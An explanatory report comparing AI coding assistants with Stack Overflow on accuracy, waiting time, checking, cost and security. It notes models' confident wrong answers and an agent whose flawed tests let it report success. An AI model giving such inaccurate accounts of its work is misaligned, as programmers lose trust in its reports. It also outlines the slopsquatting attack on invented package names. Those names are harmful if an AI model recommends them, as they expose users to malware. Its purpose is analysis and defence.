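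One question is whether it matters if the code looks up an entry in a table with `at` or `[]`, two C++ operations. In general, if the entry is missing, `at` reports an error and `[]` adds a new entry. For full marks, the model also had to explain that `[]` can't be used here because the function must not change the table, and to mention that this program never looks up a missing entry. The general rule is in any C++ reference, but finding out what this program looks up requires reading the project's code.

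People graded all the answers, using marking schemes that took an average of 12 hours each to write and refine. The models, most of them from 2025, averaged 60.2%. Some of the marks were lost only for omissions, but the false statements are more worrying. On average, the models made things up when answering 58.3% of the questions, and even Grok 4, which scored highest, did so on six of the 15 questions.

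The models scored 63.7% on questions about how library code behaves and 55.0% on questions about how the project's own code behaves. We'd expect this gap if public text helps, but the comparison is based on just five library questions and four project questions. The paper describes no tools for searching the project or running its code, so these scores are a poor guide to what a coding agent can do.

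In *SWE-QA*, Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how much access to a project's files improves a model's answers. They wrote 720 questions about 15 Python projects, and answering one required reading about three files on average. GPT-5.1 scored 61.41 out of 100 with no access to the project, 66.79 with the better of two retrieval methods, and 70.79 as an agent that could explore the files itself. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, improved more, from 51.47 to 62.44 with retrieval and 67.72 as an agent.

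These totals include marks for relevance and clarity, which a wrong answer can also earn. For correctness alone, GPT-5.1 got 9.62 out of 20 without access to the project's files, 11.45 with retrieval and 12.94 with the better of two agents. Access helped substantially, but GPT-5.1 still lost about a third of the marks even with the better agent. Agents didn't help every model. A small version of Qwen3-Coder scored 57.44 overall with one of them, compared with 64.86 with simple retrieval, probably because it planned its searches poorly.

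The questions were also somewhat artificial. Models generated them from templates based on real GitHub discussions, and Peng and colleagues then checked and edited them by hand. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers.

Models probably score higher on public projects than they would on private code, since the public projects may have been in their training data. Peng and colleagues included three projects where this was less likely, and the models averaged 64.98 on them, compared with 68.59 on the other twelve. But the averages for those twelve ranged from 62.01 to 75.42, so the three projects may just have been harder. Truly private code isn't in the training data at all, so a model depends entirely on what the programmer or agent provides about it.

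### What running code adds, and what 2026 models can do

Retrieval supplies missing facts, and running the code shows whether the answer works. If an agent uses a pandas option that doesn't exist, Python stops with an error that names the option, and the agent can look up the right one. This works equally well for new libraries, rarely used ones and a company's own code. The agent can also read the source code of many libraries, because it is installed with them on the programmer's computer.

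Running the code would probably have exposed many of the wrong or invented functions that Kabir and colleagues found in ChatGPT's answers, but much of the code with wrong logic would have run without producing an error.

None of the studies in this section separately measures the benefit of running code. Shah and colleagues say they did not test agents that run code, and the agents in Peng and colleagues' study differ from plain retrieval in several ways.

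Nearly all the models in these tests are also from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are far more capable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

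The 27-hour figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Even a 12-hour task is much longer than a typical Stack Overflow question, and a model can't finish one without finding information it lacks and fixing its own mistakes. A 2026 agent would therefore probably score much higher on StackRepoQA than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did.

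METR's results don't show how much too low, because METR did not sort its tasks by whether the technology was new, rare or private. The tasks with the longest horizons also have answers that can be checked, which helps the models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speedup in progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check the results, and warned that it may not extend to other work. METR also tried tasks that need more judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A question about why a file won't load is like the checkable tasks, while a question about how to organize a large program for the next ten years is more like the tasks that need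 judgment.

The closest evidence on private code comes from AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons (the length of tasks that models can complete) projected from benchmark scores with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and much of what it requires may not be written down. These figures measure task length, so they can't be converted into a percentage of correct answers.

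However capable a model is, without retrieval it has no information about an option that pandas added after its training cutoff, and it can't read a settings file that nobody gives it. These studies don't test whether a 2026 agent with web access still does worse on new software, rare libraries or private code. The gap is probably small where there is a good manual or the agent can try things out. It is likely to be largest where the answer exists only in somebody's memory, such as a former colleague's reason for choosing an odd encoding in 2009. An agent can't retrieve that, and a forum can help only if the person who knows reads the question.

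## How long it takes to get a working answer

An AI assistant usually replies within a minute or two, while a new forum question may wait for hours or never get an answer. But the first reply often isn't a working answer. If the assistant suggests reading `customers.csv` as Latin-1 and this garbles some of the names, the programmer still has to notice the damage and get a better fix.

### Where the time goes

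Getting a working answer takes up to five steps: stating the problem, waiting, reading the reply, adapting it, and trying again if it fails. The time each step takes depends on where the programmer looks for help.

| Step | Archived answer | New forum question | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the problem | Paste the error message or choose search terms | Write a post that strangers can follow | Paste the error message and relevant code |
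| Waiting | Almost none | Minutes to days, sometimes with no answer at all | Usually seconds to a minute or two |
| Reading | Compare several pages and their comments | Read the few answers that arrive | Read one reply, often with several suggestions |
| Adapting | Fit somebody else's code to the problem | Little, if the post described the problem well | Little, if the assistant has the code |
| Trying again | Try another answer or search again | Comment or edit the question, then wait again | Paste the new error message |

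Programmers looking for an archived answer spend most of their time searching and reading, and some of that time is wasted. *Always Nice and Confident, Sometimes Wrong* (2023) quotes a user who complained that Google's top result was a thread whose only answer called the question a duplicate and linked to another thread.

Most of the time it takes to get an answer to a new question is spent waiting, but the programmer can often do other work meanwhile. A question answered after 13 hours may take only 20 minutes of the programmer's attention. The delay matters much more if the problem blocks all other work.

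### How long forums take to reply

Stack Overflow's response time is often quoted as 11 minutes, the median time to an answer in a 2011 study by Mamykina and colleagues. *Always Nice and Confident, Sometimes Wrong*, for example, compares that figure with a few seconds for ChatGPT. The site was less than three years old at the time of the study, which found that more than 92% of questions got an answer. In the early 2010s, the median wait was about 15 minutes for a first answer and 24 minutes for the answer the asker accepted, and 8.7% of questions had no answer.

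Even when the typical wait was short, some people waited much longer. *Understanding the factors for fast answers*, which predates ChatGPT, found tens of thousands of questions that took more than a week to get an accepted answer. It also noted that the sites' reward systems took little or no account of speed.

The best answer can take even longer. *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) measured how long Stack Overflow questions took to get a first answer and the answer readers eventually rated highest, and how long that top-rated answer took to reach the top of the page. Many questions got their best answer within minutes, but for 10% of them that answer took more than a year to reach the top. The asker may have had a good answer long before then, so this delay matters more to later readers.

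There seem to be no published response times for the whole of Stack Overflow in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from a smaller sister site for Ethereum blockchain programmers. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (Abdelaziz, 2026) analyzed all 54,637 questions posted there from 2016 to 2025. The table shows five of those years.

| Year | Questions | Never answered | Median wait for first answer, if answered | Answered questions with an accepted answer |
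|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4,014 | 12.5% | 2.3 hours | 59.7% |
| 2018 | 10,392 | 14.0% | 1.4 hours | 48.4% |
| 2022 | 8,316 | 18.1% | 3.4 hours | 40.2% |
| 2024 | 2,411 | 20.2% | 8.4 hours | 37.5% |
| 2025 | 873 | 31.0% | 12.8 hours | 35.2% |

The median wait of 12.8 hours in 2025 makes the site look faster than it was, because it leaves out questions that nobody answered. At the 2025 rate, 69 of every 100 people who post a question eventually get an answer, about 35 of them within 12.8 hours. The median wait for all 100 is the time by which 50 have an answer, so it must be longer than 12.8 hours.

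The problem is worse for accepted answers. Only about 24% of questions from 2025 had one, compared with 52% of those from 2016. When fewer than half of questions have an accepted answer, there is no median wait across all askers, however quickly some of them received one.

One way to avoid this mistake is to count an unanswered question as still waiting instead of dropping it. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) did this for the help forum of Galaxy, a platform for analyzing scientific data. Of 6,226 discussions, 3,270 had an accepted answer, and the analysis treated the rest as waits of unknown length. This method also accounts for recent questions having had less time to get an answer.

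Stack Overflow has far more users than the Ethereum site, so its waits may be shorter, but its success rate has fallen too. As mentioned above, 43% of the questions posted in the five months after ChatGPT's release had no answer by the end of that period. *An Empirical Study on Logging Evolution On Stack Overflow* (2026) found that by 2024, more than half of the questions about logging (the records programs keep of what they do) had no accepted answer.

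Figures for the site's whole history don't show this decline. *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 69% of Stack Overflow's 24 million questions had been resolved by December 2023. Most of those questions date from years when the site was busier, so a question posted today is probably less likely to be resolved.

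Some questions are also closed before anyone solves the problem. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*, moderators began closing questions faster and more often in 2014. A quick closure at least saves the asker from waiting longer. If a question is closed as a duplicate, the linked earlier question may solve the problem within minutes, but the asker has to start again if it doesn't match.

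### Why the waits have grown

The waits may be longer because the questions are harder, not because people have become slower at answering the same ones. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort 54,600 Stack Overflow questions about Python by difficulty. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%, while the share of basic questions fell from a pre-release average of 33.5% to about 6.7%. Programmers were probably taking the easy questions to AI tools.

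A beginner with an easy question might therefore wait less than the 2025 median. On the Ethereum site, questions about the programming language Solidity had a median wait of 2.0 hours across the ten years, compared with 5.7 hours for questions about tools and deployment. But Abdelaziz found that changes in the mix of subjects explained almost none of the fall in accepted answers after 2022. Harder questions could still be the cause, since questions can become harder within the same subject.

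The asker's reputation on the site also seems to matter. Users with fewer than 10 reputation points accepted an answer to 19.8% of their questions, while those with at least 10,000 points did so for 66.8%. Part of the difference may be that newcomers leave without marking an answer that worked. Experienced users have also learned how to write questions that others can answer. A programmer posting for the first time probably has a lower chance of success than the site's average.

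### How long AI tools take to reply

AI reply times vary too, but over a much smaller range. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) used 68 tasks, including writing and debugging code. Frontier models took roughly 1 to 3 seconds on trivial tasks and 40 to 90 seconds on very hard ones.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) measured reply times on engineering exam questions, which are a rough stand-in for difficult programming questions. The median ranged from 32 seconds for Grok 4 to 58 seconds for GPT-5, including retrieval time. Grok 4's slowest reply took almost eight and a half minutes. All four models took longer on questions they got wrong, probably because those questions were harder for them. Programmers would therefore tend to wait longest on questions that need another attempt.

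The number of attempts usually matters more than the wait for each reply. If each attempt takes *t* minutes and works with probability *p*, and one failure doesn't affect the next attempt, the average time to a working answer is *t* ÷ *p*. Suppose an attempt takes 5 minutes, including 30 seconds of waiting for the model, and works half the time. The programmer then needs 10 minutes on average. Instant replies would reduce this to 9 minutes, while raising the success rate to 80% would reduce it to just over 6.

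One failed answer often makes another more likely. A model that has no information about a renamed pandas option may repeat the old name in a reworded answer. The programmer can avoid further repeats by pasting in the relevant manual page or looking elsewhere. Pasting in the new error message can also help, because it contains information about what went wrong.

A coding agent does some of this retrying itself. Its first reply may take longer than a chatbot's because it reads files and runs the program before answering, but the programmer may have to retry fewer times. Comparing only the time to the first reply would make the agent look worse than it is.

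Retrying takes much longer on a forum than with an AI tool. If the first answer fails, the programmer may have another long wait, though someone who has already answered might respond quickly to a comment. When the programmer is using archived answers, the next one to try may be further down the same page.

### ChatGPT and Stack Overflow timed on the same tasks

*Which is a better programming assistant?*, the experiment whose code-quality results appear above, is also the most direct comparison of speed, although it is small and dates from 2023. The researchers assigned 44 computer science students to tasks by experience, then chose at random which tool each would use. Each student had an hour for one task, and each task had three to five students per group. Screen recordings showed when the code first ran and when it first passed a test.

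On the three algorithm tasks, the ChatGPT group got code running sooner, after an average of 16 to 25 minutes depending on the task, compared with 31 to 55 minutes for the Stack Overflow group. The lead was usually smaller by the time the code passed a test. On a task about counting prime numbers, it shrank from about 15 minutes to 10.

The ChatGPT group also took longer to get from first running the code to first passing a test. On the prime-number task, the average gap was about 7 minutes with ChatGPT and less than 2 with Stack Overflow. The researchers suggest that participants needed this time to fix errors and outdated information in ChatGPT's answers.

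The one-hour limit exaggerates this difference, though, because someone who gets code running late can't have a long gap before the hour ends. On another algorithm task, nobody in the Stack Overflow group passed a test. Two of them got their code running after about 48 and 59 minutes, and the paper records their gaps as 12 minutes and 1 minute, which is the time they had left. The prime-number task avoids this problem because all six participants passed a test, but one ChatGPT user who needed 20 minutes accounts for most of the difference there.

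The researchers found no significant difference in speed on the library task, which was to extract text from images. The average time to pass a first test was 47 minutes with ChatGPT and 44 with Stack Overflow. But one of the three ChatGPT users and two of the three Stack Overflow users never passed a test, and the researchers entered their times as 60 minutes, so the true averages would be longer. The fastest person used Stack Overflow and passed a test after 13 minutes.

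The two debugging tasks showed no significant difference either. Both groups averaged between 4 and 5 minutes to fix a wrong file path, and nobody fixed the two division-by-zero bugs within the hour. With so few people, only a very large difference would have been significant, so these results don't show that the tools were equally fast.

Participants explained afterward what had helped them and what had slowed them down. ChatGPT users most often praised it for generating and explaining code (16 mentions) and for giving them ideas (15). Their main complaint was wrong or outdated answers (25), and 7 comments were about having to understand the generated code before improving it. Stack Overflow users most often praised its links (7), and a few said it made explicit error messages easy to resolve (3). They complained that there weren't enough answers (11), that explanations lacked detail (6),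 and that searching took skill (5).

These reasons fit the results fairly well. An algorithm task asks for new code, which ChatGPT can write at once, while someone searching Stack Overflow has to find and combine pieces. An error message, by contrast, gives a searcher the exact words to look for. The one-hour limit left little time to post a question and wait for a reply, so the experiment mainly compared ChatGPT with archived answers. A comparison with new questions would probably have favored ChatGPT much more.

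### Why quick replies may not shorten the whole task

No later experiment seems to have repeated this comparison with current AI tools. Several have compared programmers working with and without AI, usually on whole tasks rather than single questions. The best known is METR's randomized trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail.

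Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, developers could still use search engines, so they still had access to Stack Overflow's archive.

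Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Waiting for the AI explains little of this. In the screen recordings the researchers analyzed, developers spent only 4% of their time on AI-assisted tasks waiting for its output. If a task would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, instant replies would reduce the 119 minutes to about 114.

When they could use AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, but they also had to write prompts and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they often knew things about the code that the AI didn't. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to smaller projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time. Earlier experiments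 they cite found that AI shortened set coding tasks by 21% and 56%.

The developers also misjudged AI's effect on their speed. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Surveys in which programmers report how much time AI saves them may therefore be badly wrong.

The 19% slowdown is now out of date. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the first results. Ten developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reports an overall speedup of 6%, which varied by task and developer.

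The true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long tasks took. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much (METR, 2026).

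Models have improved greatly since then. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant tried to speed up the same AI training script. Participants were randomly assigned Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't show how much time either model saved compared with searching a forum.

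## Who checks the answer and what errors get through

Checking is much of the work of getting a working answer, and on a forum many people can share it. The asker tries the answer, voters and commenters assess it in public, and later readers can see what they thought. A programmer who asks an AI assistant has to check the reply alone or have an agent run tests on it.

### Public and private checking

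| Problem with the answer | Forum | Asker alone with an AI reply | Agent running tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code doesn't run | The asker usually notices and leaves a comment | The asker notices on the first run | The agent reads the error and tries again |
| The code runs but is wrong | A reader with different data may notice, perhaps years later | The asker has to inspect the results | A test catches it if somebody included the right case |
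| The code is insecure | A reader who knows about security may leave a warning | The asker may never notice, because the program works | Ordinary tests miss it, but a security test may catch it |
| The advice is out of date | A comment may warn readers, though the answer often stays the same | The asker notices if the code fails or the manual disagrees | The agent sees errors and warnings, but not old advice that still works |

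If a forum answer suggests Latin-1 encoding, a comment warning that it loses curly apostrophes helps everyone who reads it later, but a programmer who finds the same fault in an AI assistant's reply fixes only their own file.

Public checking works only if people read the page. Only the asker has checked a new answer, and some pages get only a few dozen views. Mistakes that nobody corrects also stay on the page for later readers. As described above, only about a fifth of the answers that Zhang and colleagues identified as outdated ever got an update.

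### Why programmers missed ChatGPT's errors

After grading ChatGPT's answers, Kabir and colleagues at Purdue University tested how well programmers could check them. They recruited seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one professional software engineer. Each had 20 minutes to compare ChatGPT's answers with human answers to as many as eight Stack Overflow questions, and they completed about five on average. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly.

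The two answers to each question appeared in the same format and in random order. Participants could run the code, search the web and read documentation, but they couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT.

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and failed to recognize incorrect answers 39% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% contained errors. This is less surprising because most of ChatGPT's answers in the test were wrong, and some participants may have knowingly preferred a useful answer with a small mistake. But the errors they missed are a problem whatever the reasons for their preferences.

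Participants could usually tell the two sources apart, correctly identifying ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time. Seven of the 12 said ChatGPT's logical explanations and complete, readable solutions had made them believe a wrong answer. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although how well people said they knew a topic was not significantly related to whether they missed errors. Four liked the polite, well-structured language. One participant said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

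In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, Kabir and colleagues found that ChatGPT's language was more formal and confident than people's. ChatGPT used phrases such as "this will certainly fix it", while people wrote things like "I guess" and warned more often about side effects. Readers who see "I guess" know to be careful, but they had no such cue from ChatGPT's tone when it was wrong.

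All 12 participants tried out code from at least one answer, but they often missed errors that would have taken a lot of testing or reading to find. Twenty minutes left little time for either. They also had no problem of their own to solve, whereas a programmer with a broken `customers.csv` would at least try the fix on the file. The 39% figure is not a reliable estimate for today's tools because the study had so few participants and used a model as old as GPT-3.5. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a good explanation can still make a wrong answer convincing.

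### Why Stack Overflow bans AI-written answers

Stack Overflow temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers within a week of its release because too few of them were correct, according to Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow temporarily suspend responses from OpenAI’s ChatGPT chatbot* (2022). In July 2026, Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) prohibited all use of generative AI in writing posts, even to reword an answer.

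The site needed this rule even though readers vote on every answer, because the voting system depended on bad answers taking some effort to write. With ChatGPT, anyone could produce a plausible answer in seconds, but checking it still took an expert's time. *SOGPTSpotter* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how people posted large numbers of answers that they often lacked the expertise to check, which overloaded the volunteers who maintained the site's standards.

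Their example is a question about Git, a program that records changes to code. The asker wanted to undo their latest saved change, and ChatGPT gave neat, numbered instructions for using `git delete commit`, a command that doesn't exist. Anyone who tries the command will soon find that out, but a moderator can't try every command in every new post.

Suppose it takes one minute to generate and post an answer and ten minutes to check it. One person posting for an hour would create ten hours of work for reviewers. Even if most of the answers were correct, the reviewers would still have to find the wrong ones.

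The ban lets moderators remove a post because its author used AI, without proving that the post is wrong. This saves effort only if they can recognize AI writing. Ma and colleagues built a detector that compares a post with ChatGPT's answer to the same question, and moderators removed 47 posts that it had flagged. The removals suggest that the moderators agreed the posts were probably AI-written, but don't show how many contained errors. The ban also excludes correct AI answers and stops someone with limited English from using AI to polish an answer they have tested.

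*Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a Reddit community, to estimate the effects of Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers. After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow were longer than those on Reddit and received more upvotes. But users posted fewer questions and answers, and the number of first-time contributors seems to have fallen. It is hard to know how much of this the ban caused, because ChatGPT had come out only days earlier and gave people another reason to leave. The additional upvotes also show only that readers liked the answers better, which doesn't establish that the answers were more accurate.

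### What programmers say they trust

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked people how much they trusted the output of AI tools and agents in their work. Of the 14,304 who replied, 48.0% said they trusted it when they could easily verify it. Only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important work decisions, while 16.3% trusted it for many tasks but not for those decisions. Another 16.3% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and 12.3% didn't trust it for most work tasks.

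Stack Overflow changed its question about trust in AI between its 2025 and 2026 surveys. The 2025 survey asked whether people trusted the accuracy of AI output, and 33% said they did, while 46% said they didn't, as Waters (2026) reports in *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy*. The 2026 survey had four answers that expressed some trust, including trusting the output when it was easy to verify. Stack Overflow adds these four together and reports that 87% of respondents trust AI output, up from 31% the year before. Someone who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could have chosen the easy-to-verify answer in 2026 and been counted as trusting AI output without having changed their mind.

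The 31% figure is also doubtful. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) put trust at 29%, which matches neither the 33% in the survey results nor the 31% in the later comparison. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) gives 31% as the share of people who *distrusted* AI's accuracy in 2024, so somebody may have mistaken distrust for trust. Trust may well have risen as the models improved, but we can't tell from these surveys by how much.

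The respondents weren't a random sample either. Our World in Data points out that frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the survey. These users may be more skeptical of AI than other programmers, or more used to checking answers against a public page.

In a Stack Overflow survey, about 93% of 13,945 respondents considered cited sources in AI answers at least somewhat important (52.1% very important, 26.5% important and 14.0% somewhat important). A link to a Stack Overflow page lets the programmer read the votes and comments, so the AI answer gets some of the benefit of public checking. But people can value sources without opening them. In the same survey, Stack Overflow found that 16% were visiting the site more to check where AI answers came from. The programmer also has to read the linked page to confirm that it supports the answer.

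Programmers can reasonably trust an answer that is easy to verify, but they may misjudge how easy it is. Waters reports that 66% of respondents to a 2025 survey complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and that 45% said debugging AI-generated code took more time. An answer that is almost right may need more checking than one that fails immediately.

### Invented software packages

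A package is ready-made code that a programmer can install with a single command. Most Python packages come from a public registry called PyPI, and most JavaScript packages come from one called npm. If an assistant recommends a package that doesn't exist, the installation normally fails, so the programmer finds out at once.

Anyone can register an unused package name. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker can ask models for code, collect the names of nonexistent packages that appear in the answers, and upload malware under those names. Trying an answer is usually a good way to check it, but a programmer who tries one that names such a package will install it successfully and run the attacker's code on their computer.

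*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models on about 40,000 programming prompts each: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned in the answers didn't exist at the time. Across all five models, the rates were 2.3% and 3.1% on two sets of real Stack Overflow questions, and 4.8% and 5.4% on two sets of questions written by a model.

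An earlier study using the same prompts found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones in 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, had a rate of 4.8%, so the best open models seem to have caught up. Commercial models have improved much less. The best one in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, already had a rate of 3.6%.

Asking a second model may not catch an invented package, because all five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 names. Searching the package registry is more reliable, and a coding agent can do it automatically. Churilov did not test agents or retrieval, which could eliminate many of these errors. Several of the tested models were also smaller or older than the best ones available in 2026.

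A package isn't necessarily safe because it is in the registry. Of 2,282 names the models invented, 25 were in the registries about six months later, and at least one of those packages had contained malware. Researchers sometimes reserve such names to protect people, so the other registrations weren't necessarily attacks. But the models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware. Most invented names are harmless, but installing even one malicious package can do serious harm.

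Small models that run on a programmer's own computer may be worse. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), an automated checker flagged 179 of 823 package suggestions from such models (22%). About half of the flagged packages didn't exist, and the rest looked suspicious, often because their names resembled those of well-known packages.

Even automated checkers can mistake real package names for invented ones. For example, Python code refers to an image-processing library as `skimage`, but the package to install is `scikit-image`. Churilov's earlier results counted some such names as invented, and fixing this and other mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Neither study measured how often people on Q&A sites recommend packages that don't exist, so we can't say how much safer forum answers are in this respect.

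### Security flaws in AI code and forum code

Insecure code is harder to notice than a missing package because it can work for the person who asked and cause no harm until somebody exploits it.

*Just another copy and paste?* (Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams, 2024) compared 108 pieces of Java code from Stack Overflow answers to security-related questions with code ChatGPT wrote for the same questions. CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of faults, found 302 faults in the Stack Overflow code and 248 in ChatGPT's.

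But 83 of the Stack Overflow pieces of code had at least one fault, compared with 87 of ChatGPT's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A programmer who copied one piece was therefore about equally likely to get a fault from either source. Some of the faults were just poor code, such as a comparison that always gives the same result.

ChatGPT put passwords or other credentials directly in the code more often than Stack Overflow did (36 cases to 20), while the Stack Overflow code had more weak encryption or hashing (122 to 95). The Stack Overflow answers dated from 2008 to 2017, so some of their encryption advice may have been acceptable at the time. Ordinary tests would not catch this kind of outdated advice, because the old method still runs. The ChatGPT results are old too, since they came from GPT-3.5.

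An answer can also solve the problem the programmer asked about but leave a security flaw in place. In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 on 300 Stack Overflow questions whose code contained security flaws. One person asked why extra characters were appearing at the ends of web addresses. Their code also contained `verify=False`, which turns off the check that a website is genuine. All three models fixed the extra characters, but none mentioned the security problem.

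For half of the questions, somebody on Stack Overflow had already pointed out a security problem, and the models gave a warning in 22% to 40% of these cases. For the other half, nobody on the forum had mentioned security, and the researchers had altered the code so that the models were less likely to recognize it from training. The models gave a warning in 12% to 17% of those cases.

These results show that forum users and models can complement each other. Forum users caught many flaws that the models missed, and the models caught some that forum users had apparently overlooked. We can't use the results to compare how often each group catches flaws, because the researchers chose the questions according to whether forum users had noticed the flaws. The models explained the cause in 91% to 95% of their warnings, compared with 82% for forum users.

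The forum's warnings can also make AI code safer. *SOSecure* (2025) describes a system that finds relevant Stack Overflow discussions and gives them to a model to help it fix security flaws in its code. In tests on several datasets, the system significantly reduced the number of flaws.

### Can automated tests replace human checking?

Programmers could avoid much of this work by having an agent test its own code. Tests are fast, and the agent can repeat them after every change. They are especially useful against the problem in the Purdue study, where people believed wrong answers because they were well written, since a polished explanation has no effect on a test's result.

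But code can pass its tests and still be unsafe. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 119 programming tasks in five languages and collected 100 attempts at each task. Every task involved a possible security flaw, but the instructions didn't mention security. They tested whether each program worked, and then whether it withstood an attack.

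GPT-5.6 Sol's code passed the ordinary tests but failed the security test in 13% of attempts, compared with 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since 94% of Gemini's attempts passed the ordinary tests, about three in ten of its apparently working programs were insecure. These rates are probably higher than those for everyday code, because the researchers chose tasks where security mattered.

Newer models generally did better. The 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol compares with about 30% for GPT-4o, released two years earlier. But some new models made mistakes that older ones had avoided. In one text-search task, older models wrote code that looked for the exact words the user typed. The newest large models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treated those words as a search pattern, so an attacker could enter a pattern that would tie up the computer. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise programmers to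 repeat their security checks whenever they change models.

Nearly all the models failed on log injection. Programs often keep a log with one event per line. If a program copies a user's message into the log without removing line breaks, the user can add a fake entry. An ordinary test with a one-line message would pass, and the programmer might never think to try one with two lines.

The researchers caught these flaws with automated tests, so software can check for security, but somebody has to know which attacks to test for. Once an expert has written a good test, many programmers can use it, much as many forum readers can benefit from one useful comment.

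A well-designed library can also prevent mistakes by programmers who may not know about a risk. When programs had to verify a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The Python library would not continue unless the code specified which signing method to accept, so almost every Python program specified one.

An agent can write both code and tests, but it may make the same mistake in each. If it assumes that `customers.csv` uses Latin-1, it may create a test file in Latin-1, load it successfully and report that everything works. A more capable agent would be more likely to inspect the original bytes and notice the apostrophe. If the file doesn't show which encoding is right, the agent needs someone who knows what the customers' names should be.

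This kind of human checking can take much less time than reading every line of code. The programmer can look at a few results and make sure the tests include the difficult cases. Someone who has seen the forum comment about curly apostrophes would know to include the name O’Brien.

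## What a solved problem costs

Accuracy, waiting and checking all affect what a programmer pays for help, even when the help is free. One way to compare them is to put them in money. The expected cost of taking a problem to one source of help is:

`E = m + w(a + i) + (1 − q)[eL + (1 − e)F]`

The programmer pays the first part whether or not the answer works. Here *m* is the price, *w* is the value of an hour of the programmer's time, and *a* is the active time in hours, including checking. Idle time, *i*, includes only waiting that the programmer can't use for other work.

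The second part is the cost of failure. The answer works with probability *q* and fails with probability 1 − *q*. If it fails, the programmer misses the error with probability *e* and suffers a loss, *L*. Otherwise they try something else, which costs *F*. A forum question that nobody answers also counts as a failure, but the asker always notices it.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler formula to compare AI models, dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. This is the earlier calculation of the average time to a working answer, with money in place of minutes. The longer formula gives the same result if time costs nothing, the programmer notices every failure, and the next step is always another identical attempt. Then *E* = *m* + (1 − *q*)*E*, so *E* = *m* ÷ *q*.

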